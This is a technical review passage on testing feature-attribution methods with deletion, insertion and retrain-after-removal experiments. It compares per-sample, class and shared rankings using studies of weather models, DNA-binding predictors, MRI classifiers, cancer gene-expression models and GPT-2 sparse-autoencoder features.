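Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, use random order and a model-free control together. GNN-VIEW is a tool for inspecting weather and ocean models that pass information along a graph of points on the globe. The weather model they tested takes in two past states of the atmosphere, about 4.8 million numbers in total. These make up 166 fields, each covering one variable, such as temperature at a certain height, at one of the two times. The user picks one predicted value at one place as the target, and the tool attributes it to the inputs with Integrated Gradients.

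Lucatelli and colleagues deleted inputs by setting them to their training means, and measured how far the target prediction moved in either direction. They deleted single numbers in one test and whole fields across the globe in another. They never deleted the target variable's own previous value at the same place, because the model copies it straight to the output and any ranking that put it first would have looked good. The controls were random order, averaged over three draws, and an order based on the total size of the values in each field.

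They ran these tests on 50 random targets and on 50 targets with very large errors, with a cap of ten per type of variable. In both groups, the attributions found influential inputs better than either control. When they removed each of the 166 fields alone, the size of the effect correlated more strongly with the field's share of the attribution than with its share of the input magnitude. This is good evidence that the attributions reflect the model and not just the size of its inputs.

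Lucatelli and colleagues compute a new ranking of the fields for every target, so their comparison with random order is not evidence for a shared set of fields. Grouping numbers into fields makes the features coarser, but it doesn't make the ranking shared. The two targets they examine in detail suggest that the rankings can differ a lot. For a temperature forecast during Hurricane Laura, the same temperature field six hours earlier dominated the ranking. For rainfall at the same place and time, attribution was spread fairly evenly across the fields, and the previous rainfall was not in the top ten. To test a shared ranking, one could rank the fields by their average attribution share over some targets, then delete them in that order for other targets.

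That test would also need more than three random orders. If one of the 166 fields dominates, it will be among the first ten in only 6% of random orders, so there is about an 83% chance that none of the three orders would have it in the first ten.

### When the chance level varies

Chance levels can also differ between parts of the same study. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, examined models that predict where transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off, bind to DNA. Each protein tends to bind to a short pattern called a motif. A common test finds the stretch of DNA with the highest total attribution and measures how much of the known motif it covers. For a motif of length $L$ in a window of $N$ letters, a randomly placed stretch covers on average about

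$$\pi_0 = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

of the motif. With windows of 512 letters and motifs of 6 to 21 letters, this chance level ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427 across 268 transcription factors. That is a 3.6-fold difference that has nothing to do with any model. The chance level also depends on what we mean by random. Motifs tend to lie near the middle of the window, and for a protein called CTCF, allowing for this raises the chance level from 0.0385 to 0.0697.

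Han and Kim then trained models for five of the proteins and rescaled each score $s$ to $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance level adjusted for position. The rescaled score is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect recovery. GATA1, which an earlier study had classified as a partial failure, had the second-highest score of the five, 0.479. SP1 and TBP scored about −0.04, so the attributions for them did no better than a method that ignores the DNA sequence.

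Their deletion curves had a more basic problem. Such curves assume that the model won't predict binding once all the evidence for it is removed, but for CTCF, an input with every letter masked still scored 0.596, above the decision boundary of 0.5. When letters were deleted in attribution order, the score started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 letters, rose to 0.767 after 128, and ended at 0.596. When they were deleted in random order, the first step lowered the score to 0.401, so the randomly chosen letters appeared more important than those the attributions ranked highest.

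We can't tell from this whether the attributions were bad, because the model seems to have treated the masking symbol as evidence for binding. A lower score therefore did not mean that more evidence was gone. But for the protein MAX, the fully masked input scored 0.032, and deletion in attribution order lowered the score far more than random deletion did. Han and Kim recommend reporting the fully masked input's score, which takes one run of the model, before showing any curve.

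### Controls for a claim about shared inputs

A study that claims to have found inputs that matter across samples should therefore include:

1. The output on intact samples and on samples with every feature replaced. If the two are close, or the curve rises as features disappear, the replacement value needs to change before any comparison of rankings.
2. At least 99 random orders, each applied to all the held-out samples, with their spread and the number that do at least as well as the ranking.
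3. Rankings by input size, variance and activity, computed on the same training samples as the attributions.
4. A ranking that is informative about the task but not about this model, such as each feature's correlation with the label or the ranking from a different type of model.
5. The per-sample order and the best fixed order that a search can find, to show how much room there was for improvement.

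If a ranking beats random order but not the model-free rankings, it may still be a useful list of inputs to keep, but computing attributions was unnecessary. If it also beats the model-free rankings but only ties with the ranking from another model, the inputs it ranks highly probably matter for the task, though we learn little from it about how this particular model works. That might be enough for a biologist choosing genes to measure, but not for someone auditing the model.

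## How does the way an input is removed change the result?

When a deletion test replaces values in a sample, the altered sample may be unlike anything in the training data. If the test turns half the pixels of a photograph grey and the model's confidence drops, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the drop may only be due to how unusual the altered photograph is.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how completely this can hide the quality of a ranking. They studied a network that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches of each scan in the order given by several attribution methods and in random order, using four ways of removing a patch. The scores are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better:

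| Way of removing a patch | Random order | Best attribution method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, far below any real intensity | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.009 |
| White, far above any real intensity | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.077 |
| The scan's own minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.153 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.176 |

Attention masking makes the network skip the patch. A transformer can do this because it processes an image as a list of patches. The best score hardly changes between rows, but the random score changes a lot. With black patches, the network's confidence drops sharply whichever patches are removed first, so a good ranking looks no better than a random one.

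Poolpol and colleagues also conclude that how the methods rank depends on the replacement. Their evidence for this is weaker, since the two leading methods were never more than 0.010 apart.

A random-order baseline corrects for the damage from odd inputs only if that damage is the same in both orders. Removing pixels in attribution order might leave one large hole in an image, while removing them in random order leaves many small ones. One may hurt the model's performance more than the other.

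### Zero, mean, blur, noise and resampled values

Zero is the simplest replacement for a removed input, but its meaning depends on the data. It means black in a photograph, an inactive gene in a tissue sample, and the average in a table with standardised columns. A model may treat any of these as evidence, as the DNA-binding models in the previous section seem to have done with the masking symbol.

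The training mean is a more typical value, but it can be an impossible one, such as 0.3 for a yes-or-no column. Replacing an input with its mean has little effect on samples where the input was already close to that mean. In the toy model, replacing S with its mean changes nothing, because S never varies. Replacing P1 with its mean of 1.25 lowers the output for sample 1 by 3.75 and raises it for the other three by 1.25, so the average output stays at 8.

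The averaged curve is flat at 8 for every shared order. The same happens in any linear model, because replacing a whole column with its mean doesn't change the column's average. A shared test with mean replacement therefore has to measure something other than the raw output, such as accuracy, the probability of each sample's predicted class, or the size of the output's change regardless of direction.

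Blur removes the detail in an image but keeps the rough shapes and colours, so the model may still recognise the object. Using blur can therefore change which attribution method scores best. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) proposes an attribution method for VMamba, a family of image networks. The method scored significantly higher than an earlier one on both networks tested when inputs were replaced with the mean colour, but with blur it was equivalent on one network and no worse on the other.

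Noise can either replace a value or add to it. Added noise leaves the original value underneath, so weak noise may remove very little.

Resampling, which SHAP uses, replaces a removed feature's value with values from other samples, so each replacement is at least a value that the feature really takes. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2025) distinguishes two ways of drawing these values. The marginal version ignores the remaining features, so it can produce impossible combinations when features are strongly correlated, such as a ten-year-old with a pension. The conditional version draws values that fit the remaining features, so its combinations are realistic. But unlike the marginal version, it can give credit to features the model doesn't use, because they help predict features it does use.

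### Different replacements favour different methods

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It tested 11 replacement values, including zero, average and random colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and images with part of their frequency content scrambled. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value, both for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and for a vision transformer. A researcher could therefore favour a method by choosing the replacement value.

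Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion for ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. They measured how far each altered image was from its nearest neighbour in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images fairly close to it. The stable ranking may mainly show which methods restore a recognisable image soonest.

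Even in a linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the best order for deleting features depends on how we remove them. Replacing feature $j$ with zero lowers the output by $w_j x_j$, so the best order sorts features by that product. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference gives this order, as do several other methods. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to the feature, the output changes by $w_j/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_j$. The best order then depends only on the weights, which favours methods that use the plain gradient.

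Picard and colleagues prove both results, though their second proof appears to have the order backwards. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so removing the features with the most negative weights first gives the lowest deletion curve. The best order still depends only on the weights.

For example, suppose two features in a linear model have weights 1 and 3, and their values in one sample are 10 and 1. Replacing each value with zero lowers the output by 10 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so the first matters more. Adding noise of size 0.5 to each value instead changes the output by 0.5 and 1.5, so the second matters more.

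The way a feature is removed can determine whether a shared ranking appears to exist, even when the model and data are the same. In a linear model, adding noise to a feature has the same effect in every sample, so one order is best for all samples. Setting the feature to zero has an effect that depends on its value $x_j$, so the best order can differ between samples.

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove information without making the image too unusual, but none of the 11 replacements they tested did both. Many also weren't neutral. When they gave ResNet50 an image made entirely of replacement values, it still predicted some class confidently in most cases.

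Filling the gap with a realistic image from a generative model doesn't solve this. In one example, a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. The attribution correctly highlights the snow, the test deletes it, and the generative model fills the gap with more snow.

They instead search for an image that brings the activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, and use its pixels as the replacement. This balanced the two aims better. It also suits a shared test because every sample gets the same replacement, but each network needs its own image.

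Researchers often use more than one replacement for removed inputs. Schinagl and colleagues average their scores over black, mean colour and blur, while Møller and colleagues use zero for deletion and blur for insertion. An average is harder to manipulate than a single choice, but it can hide disagreement between the replacements. A shared ranking is more convincing if it beats random order with zero, mean and resampled values separately than if it does so only on average.

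### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different solution, which is to train a new model on the altered data so that it no longer finds them unusual. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the mean colour.
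3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better ranking.

The results for random pixels show why they thought retraining was necessary. A ResNet-50 trained on intact ImageNet images reached 76.68% accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed for the task, so the original network's accuracy fell mostly because the input was unfamiliar.

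Under ROAR, Integrated Gradients and two other basic methods did worse than random order on all three datasets. Two methods that combine the squares or the variance of attributions over noisy copies of an image did far better than random. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAR, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

However, ROAR measures the information left in the data, not what the original model used. Suppose two genes always have the same activity and a model uses only the first. Removing the first gene ruins that model's predictions, but a model retrained without it can use the second and predict just as well. ROAR would show no loss of accuracy from removing the only gene the original model used. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) say in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* that the major limitation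 of such tests is the assumption that retrained models learn the same features as the original.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to support ROAR also illustrate the difference. All 16 features contained a common noise term, but only 4 contained the signal. When the 12 features without signal were removed first, the original linear model quickly lost accuracy, while retrained models lost none until informative features were removed too. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that deletion without retraining is misleading. But a least-squares model would use the 12 features to cancel the common noise, so deletion correctly showed that the original model depended on them, even though retrained models could do without them.

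*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why attribution methods score poorly on ROAR. Sorting attributions from most positive to most negative leaves the strongly negative pixels in the image. A pixel that counts against "cat" because it suggests "dog" is still informative, and a new network can learn from it. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the scores, which ranks pixels by magnitude regardless of sign, put the three basic methods slightly ahead of random order. A shared ranking by mean absolute attribution avoids this problem.

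Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. This keeps most of the original model intact and is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### When the mask reveals the class

Retraining creates a further problem if each sample loses different features. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) gives an example in which the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method finds the object, and the test covers it with grey. A retrained network can then answer from the position of the grey area, so its accuracy stays high and the test gives a perfect attribution a bad score.

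To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, which show the positions of the pixels the test removed but not the colour of any pixel. On CIFAR-10, the network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They describe the leak using mutual information, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ tells us about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the altered sample. Then

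$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\,|\,M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\,|\,x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining feature values, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels some of the second if the mask is hard to recognise from the altered sample. With a fixed replacement colour, a small network could identify the replaced pixels almost perfectly, so the third term is close to zero and cancels almost none of the information leaked through the mask.

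A shared ranking removes the same features from every sample, so $M$ is constant and contains no information about any sample's class. The second and third terms are therefore zero, and only the information in the feature values remains. The replacement value doesn't matter either, because a new model can't learn anything from a column that has the same value in every sample. Retraining with a shared ranking amounts to ordinary feature selection, where we drop some columns and measure how well a new model can do without them.

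If a class ranking gives every class a different mask, the mask alone identifies the class, and a retrained model could reach perfect accuracy without using any feature values. Retraining therefore can't test a class ranking unless the altered samples hide the mask. Choosing which features to remove from a held-out sample also requires knowing or predicting its class.

The leak biases comparisons between per-sample and shared rankings because it raises the accuracy of models retrained on per-sample masks. When the test removes the top features, higher accuracy counts against a ranking, so the shared ranking gets an unfair advantage. When the test keeps the top features, higher accuracy counts in a ranking's favour, so the per-sample ranking gets the advantage instead.

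Random masks don't depend on the class either, so the same leak may have affected some of the methods that did worse than random in 2018. A steep fall in accuracy after removal is still good evidence for a per-sample ranking, because accuracy fell despite any class information the mask leaked.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask harder to detect. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and 0.61 with the new filling.

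The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary. Rankings of the attribution methods with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. The filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it doesn't transfer directly to genes or table columns, which have no natural neighbours. For such data, training a model on the masks alone would at least show how much they reveal.

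### Retraining with a shared ranking

The benchmark in *AGOP-IxG*, from May 2026, avoids the leak because it applies ROAR to rankings averaged over training samples. It compares five attribution methods on the income data described earlier and on a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients with 23 columns, where the task is to predict default. One of the five, also called AGOP-IxG, filters each sample's gradient using a summary of the gradients over the training set. The scores are areas under the accuracy curve as the share of columns removed goes from 0 to 50%, averaged over four runs:

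| Ranking | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| If accuracy never fell | 0.4075 | 0.3870 |

The methods differ by at most 0.0065 on the income data and 0.0091 on the credit data, and the benchmark concludes that all five identify comparably important features. But none of the rankings lowered accuracy much, as a comparison with the last row shows. That row is calculated from the accuracies on intact data, which are 81.5% for income and 77.4% for credit. On the income data, the average accuracy along the curve (the area divided by 0.5) is still between 78.8% and 80.1%. The benchmark didn't include a random order, so we can't tell whether any of the rankings are better than chance.

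The accuracy scores on the credit dataset are especially hard to interpret. About 22% of the clients defaulted, so always predicting "no default" would be right about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the network trained on every column. Accuracy can hardly show the loss of useful information when the full model does no better than a constant prediction. A measure of how well the model ranks clients by risk would be more suitable.

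On the income data, accuracy rose to about 82% after the first 5 to 10% of columns were removed, for every method except LIME. The benchmark's explanation is that features are correlated, so a retrained model can switch to columns that carry similar information. The table's encoding of categories makes this easy. If marital status takes up several yes-or-no columns and exactly one is always "yes", a retrained model can work out any missing column from the others. This explains why accuracy doesn't fall, but not why it rises. It may rise because the network overfits less with fewer columns.

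The methods differed clearly in the same benchmark on artificial data, where the correct attributions for each sample are known. On a task built from interactions between features, the average rank correlation with the correct attributions ranged from 0.230 for LIME to 0.534 for AGOP-IxG. The methods may therefore nearly tie on real data because averaging produces similar shared rankings from quite different explanations, or because the test isn't sensitive enough to detect differences between the rankings. Running the original network on the altered test samples, with several replacement values and many random orders, would help distinguish these possibilities and would also show which columns that network relied on.

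## What have comparisons of per-sample, class and shared rankings found?

Only a few studies have compared a shared ranking with per-sample rankings on the same model, and the results depend on how varied the samples are. When tumours of 33 types share one gene ranking, removing genes in that order does much less damage than removing them in each sample's own order. When the ranking is shared only among breast tumours, removing genes in the shared order does almost as much damage.

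### How many genes a cancer prediction needs

Most of this evidence comes from one research group. In a 2023 study, Bontonou and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to classifiers trained on 9,680 tissue samples from 33 types of cancer. This led to the earlier estimates of 49 sufficient and 817 necessary genes for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

These counts use a PGU (lowest-ranked genes removed first) rounded to 0.003 and a PGI (top-ranked genes removed first) rounded to 0.95. The unrounded scores, 0.0035 and 0.9570, give about 57 and 702. The same conversion for all four models that Bontonou and colleagues tested gives:

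| Model | Balanced accuracy | Genes enough to preserve a prediction | Genes to remove to damage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 93.2% | 57 | 702 |
| Neural network | 94.7% | 322 | 707 |
| Logistic regression after diffusion | 92.5% | 87 | 408 |
| Neural network after diffusion | 94.3% | 217 | 568 |

Diffusion here means a first layer that spreads each gene's activity over genes correlated with it. In every row, the prediction stays the same even without the genes that would have been enough to produce it. But each sample had its own gene ranking, so we can't tell from these counts whether the samples share a set of important genes.

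Bontonou and colleagues tested shared rankings separately by keeping a selection of genes, setting the others to zero in every sample, and measuring the classifier's accuracy. The top genes in the class rankings were more informative than the top genes in a single ranking averaged over all samples. However, the classifier also did well with 800 genes chosen at random, even when these excluded the top-ranked genes.

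Redundancy can explain the result for random genes. The 800 genes are about 5% of the total. If 50 genes carry the same information about a tumour type, a random 5% of all genes will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. High accuracy with a set of top-ranked genes is therefore weak evidence that those particular genes matter, unless a random set of the same size is clearly less accurate.

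### One order for every tumour type

Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Explainability and its Limits in Machine Learning in Gene Expression Models*, compared per-sample and shared rankings by removing genes from the same samples in each order. They also removed genes in random order, averaging over 30 random orders. For the shared order, they scaled each sample's attributions to the same length and took the signed mean over all correctly classified test samples.

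They used the 33 cancer types, a simulated dataset with 33 classes, and a dataset of 1,210 breast tissue samples, some healthy and some cancerous. They trained each model ten times. The scores below are average prediction gaps in percent. When the top-ranked genes go first, a higher gap is better, and when the lowest-ranked go first, a lower gap is better. The random order is the baseline for both:

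| Data and model | Random | Top first, shared | Top first, per-sample | Lowest first, shared | Lowest first, per-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 cancers, neural network | 23.2 | 59.0 | 96.1 | 17.2 | 4.8 |
| 33 cancers, logistic regression | 3.1 | 33.4 | 96.0 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| Simulated, neural network | 25.5 | 49.9 | 98.5 | 20.0 | 0.3 |
| Simulated, logistic regression | 3.7 | 42.4 | 99.1 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
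| Breast, neural network | 53.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Breast, logistic regression | 88.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The shared order closes 49% of the gap between random and per-sample order for the neural network on 33 cancer types, and 33% for logistic regression. So the shared ranking identifies genes that matter across many samples, but using the same order for every sample loses more than half of the per-sample order's advantage over random order.

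On the breast data, the shared order scores almost as well as the per-sample order. This result isn't fairly comparable with the one for the 33 cancer types, because Bontonou and colleagues computed the breast attributions only for tumour samples, which makes the "shared" ranking a class ranking. The high scores are also less impressive given that a random order already reaches 88.8 with logistic regression. Genes were replaced with their average values in healthy samples, so replacing almost any set of them makes a tumour look healthier.

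With logistic regression on the 33 cancer types, the shared ranking was worse than random order at identifying genes that were safe to remove. Removing its lowest-ranked genes first produced a gap of 9.4, compared with 3.1 for removing genes at random.

The signed mean is a likely cause. Suppose a gene contributes 10 to the prediction of one cancer type and −1 to the prediction of each of the other 32, and the types are equally common. Its signed mean is −0.67, so it ranks below a gene that contributes nothing, although removing it could ruin the predictions for the first type. Its mean absolute attribution is 1.27, which would rank it above the gene that contributes nothing.

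Bontonou and colleagues also convert the neural network's shared scores into counts. They conclude that 2,810 genes are sufficient for the whole dataset and that predictions deteriorate only after the top 6,697 are removed. This conversion is unreliable for a shared order because it assumes that predictions for all samples fail at about the same point. A gap of 59% could mean that every prediction holds until 41% of the genes are removed, or that predictions for 59% of the samples fail almost immediately and the rest hold almost to the end. With 33 cancer types, some mixture of the two is more plausible than a common threshold.

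The per-sample counts also changed. On average over ten training runs, the neural network needed about 784 genes to preserve a prediction, and removing the top 637 was enough to damage it. In the earlier results, the counts were 322 and 707, which suggested much more redundancy. The score used to calculate the 784 had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points between runs, or about 280 genes, so a count from a single run can be far from the average.

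### A class that contains several subtypes

If a class is a mixture of subtypes, its ranking also has to average over the differences between them. Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues (2023), in *Expliquer la classification d’expression de gènes par la méthode des gradients intégrés*, tested this with simulated data in which one class was homogeneous and the other had one, three or five subtypes. They also used the breast data and a dataset of 606 kidney samples. Their model was a neural network with one hidden layer, and they averaged the scaled attributions over training samples of the class they wanted to explain.

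| Data | Top first, class ranking | Top first, per-sample | Lowest first, class ranking | Lowest first, per-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 98.2 | 98.7 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Kidney | 98.0 | 98.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Simulated, 1 subtype | 92.1 | 94.9 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Simulated, 3 subtypes | 96.4 | 97.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| Simulated, 5 subtypes | 96.3 | 97.4 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

The class ranking was nearly as good as the per-sample rankings in every comparison, and adding subtypes didn't widen the difference. This may be because the model only had to separate the mixed class from one homogeneous class. The replacement values were the averages of the homogeneous class, so replacing a gene typical of that class pushes every subtype towards the same wrong answer, and one ranking can work for all of them.

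The results for real tumours support the view that a good class curve doesn't imply similar samples. Bontonou and colleagues plotted the attributions of the breast tumours and saw two separate groups, but the gaps for the class ranking and the per-sample rankings were almost equal, so the deletion scores alone would not have revealed the groups.

These results are also weak evidence that a ranking carries over from training samples to new ones. Bontonou and colleagues don't specify in the poster which samples they masked. The poster's breast scores are identical to those in their comparison on 33 cancer types, where they say they averaged over test samples.

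### Simulated genes with known answers

Real tumour data don't include a list of the genes that matter, so Bontonou and colleagues simulated data in which those genes are known. They adapted latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that treats documents as mixtures of topics. In their version, samples replace documents, genes replace words, and pathways (groups of genes that work together) replace topics. Certain pathways are more likely in each class. To generate a sample, the simulation draws a pathway from the class's mixture, draws a gene from that pathway, and repeats this many times. A gene's activity is the number of times it is drawn.

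The score is the feature agreement. If $E_r$ is the set of genes that are truly informative and $E_i$ is the set of the same size at the top of the ranking, then

$$\mathrm{FA} = \frac{|E_r \cap E_i|}{|E_r|}$$

Bontonou and colleagues simulated 9,900 samples with 33 classes and 15,000 genes. The per-sample rankings found 72% of the informative genes for logistic regression and 76% for a neural network when the pathways didn't overlap, but only 43% and 45% when they did.

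In the same experiments, the PGI was at least 0.97 and the PGU at most 0.004, both nearly perfect. Rankings can therefore score extremely well on deletion tests while missing more than half of the informative genes. The attributions may still be correct, because the classifier may rely on only some of the genes in a pathway when the others carry the same information.

Bontonou and colleagues then spread each gene's attribution over the genes correlated with it. Agreement rose sharply, to 100% for three of the four combinations of model and dataset and to 96% for the other. But spreading the attributions changes what the ranking describes, since a gene that the model ignores can now rank high if it is correlated with one the model uses. The simulation also favours the method because its informative genes were designed to be in correlated groups.

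Averaging across samples also improves agreement. In the data with one, three and five subtypes, class rankings found 100%, 94.6% and 90.5% of the informative genes, while per-sample rankings found 79.9%, 69.1% and 67.8%. Chance can't explain percentages this high, because even if the homogeneous class and all five subtypes each had 500 informative genes of their own, those would make up only 6% of the 50,000 genes. Rankings for different samples may place different genes from the same pathway near the top, and averaging collects them into one list.

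For the simulation with 33 classes, Bontonou and colleagues report an agreement of 100% for the neural network's shared ranking and 74.2% for its per-sample rankings. This comparison is harder to interpret. Each class has 370 informative genes, and one ranking can't have 33 different sets of genes as its top 370, so they presumably compared the shared ranking with all the sets combined. The combined set could include as many as 12,210 of the 15,000 genes, in which case a random ranking would score 81%.

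The shared ranking with 100% agreement also had a gap of 49.9 when its top genes were deleted first, while the per-sample rankings reached 98.5. A shared ranking can contain all the right genes and still be a poor deletion order for a given class, because it mixes the genes important for that class with genes for the other 32.

### The follow-up on five datasets

Bontonou and colleagues (2024) used a different average and a different test. Their formula, given earlier, averages absolute values over training samples, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel as they do in the signed mean. Besides the dataset of 33 tumour types, they studied four others: two of breast tumours and healthy tissue (1,210 and 1,384 samples), one of five classes of breast cancer (916 samples), and one of tumours and healthy tissue from many organs (17,600 samples). Each dataset had about 13,900 to 15,400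 genes.

In this study, Bontonou and colleagues masked inputs in the averaged order rather than each sample's own order. They did this on correctly classified training samples, the same kind that produced the ranking. For datasets with only tumours and healthy tissue, they computed attributions for the tumour class alone, so the averaged order is again a class ranking. For the breast cancer subtypes and the 33 tumour types, the order averages over several classes.

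The number of top-ranked genes that had to stay in place to preserve predictions varied enormously between models. On the larger breast dataset it was:

- about 70 for logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the model's weights to exactly zero
- about 1,400 for a neural network
- about 2,700 for a graph neural network, which combines the activity of correlated genes
- about 3,600 for logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights but rarely removes any

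These four models all had balanced accuracies between 99.1% and 99.7%. So the size of the set that a shared ranking identifies can differ by a factor of 50 between models that predict about equally well, and much of the difference comes from how the researcher chose to penalise the weights. Neither 70 nor 3,600 is therefore a reliable estimate of how many genes are involved in breast cancer.

On the breast cancer subtypes, L1 logistic regression needed about 80 genes, and the other three models needed between 3,300 and 3,800. Removing genes in order, starting with the top-ranked ones, showed redundancy in some models but not others. On the larger breast dataset, removing all 1,400 of the neural network's top genes had little effect on its predictions, while L2 logistic regression failed after a small proportion of its 3,600 top genes were removed.

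Bontonou and colleagues also retrained models on selected genes, using the same genes for every sample, which avoids the leak that per-sample masks cause. On the larger breast dataset, the top 10 genes were enough for the best accuracy with every model except the graph network, which needed 100. But the 100 lowest-ranked genes also gave the best accuracy. On the subtypes, the top 500 genes were enough, and models trained on the lowest-ranked genes were only slightly worse. Random genes gave results in between.

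This result is less surprising given that a statistical test found differences between tumours and healthy tissue in about 90% of the genes in the larger breast dataset, so almost any hundred genes contain plenty of information. The ranking still had some value, because ten top-ranked genes were as useful as a hundred from the bottom, but it could not separate informative genes from uninformative ones.

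Two model-free controls of the kind described earlier were better than attributions at choosing the top genes to measure. A neural network trained on genes selected by DESeq2, a standard statistical method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups, did better than one trained on genes selected by its own attributions. Ranking genes by their mutual information with the class also gave better selections. Attributions may still describe the network more accurately than these controls do.

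The rankings also differed between models. The ten training runs of logistic regression shared more than 92% of their top 100 genes, but neural networks and graph networks gave less stable rankings. Bontonou and colleagues found that neural networks and logistic regression tended to select similar genes, while the statistical methods selected quite different ones.

On the larger breast dataset, scores from DESeq2 had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the size of the difference between tumours and healthy tissue, compared with about 0.45 for logistic regression and the neural network. On the dataset covering many organs, the graph network's top 100 genes differed between tumours and healthy tissue about as much as random genes did, even though its balanced accuracy was 99.4%. Some disagreement is expected if many sets of genes work equally well, but it makes a gene's high rank in one model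 weak evidence about the biology.

### Shared features inside a language model

Gene expression is unusual because almost every gene has some activity in every sample. The internal features of language models are mostly inactive, which creates a different problem for averages. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) studied GPT-2 Small on sentences from film reviews, using a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a model's internal activity as a long list of interpretable features, few of which are active at once.

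Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a review is positive. One was linear, and the other was a neural network restricted to 116 features. They used SHAP to attribute each probe's output to the features, then took the signed mean over 2,000 sentences to get the averaged scores.

For each of 100 sentences, they collected the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged scores. They set each feature to zero inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They then computed the rank correlation between the scores and these effects. In one version they compared only sizes, and in another they took direction into account:

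| Comparison | Linear probe, per-sample | Linear probe, averaged | Nonlinear probe, per-sample | Nonlinear probe, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Size, active features only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Direction, all candidates | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Direction, active features only | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

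The first row may overstate the advantage of per-sample scores, which won in all 100 sentences. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect because it is already zero. Features with high averaged scores are often inactive in a particular sentence, while those with high per-sample scores are usually active.

This alone can produce a strongly negative correlation. Suppose the 20 features with the highest averaged scores are all inactive in a sentence and the other 20 candidates are all active. The rank correlation will be about −0.8 even if the averaged scores are unrelated to the effects among the active features, because the 20 highest-scoring features all have zero effect.

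When Xie and Al-Moubayed compared only features that were active in the sentence, per-sample scores no longer predicted effect size better than averaged scores. The averaged scores were slightly better for the linear probe, though not statistically significantly, and clearly better for the nonlinear probe. A shared ranking may therefore predict effect size at least as well as individual explanations when it is known which features are active. Averaging probably removes some noise from the individual scores.

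The results are slightly more favorable to per-sample scores under a different control, which adjusts for how active each feature was. The scores still correlated with the size of the effects, at 0.184 for the linear probe and 0.150 for the nonlinear one, so they contain some information beyond activity. There is no matching figure for the averaged scores.

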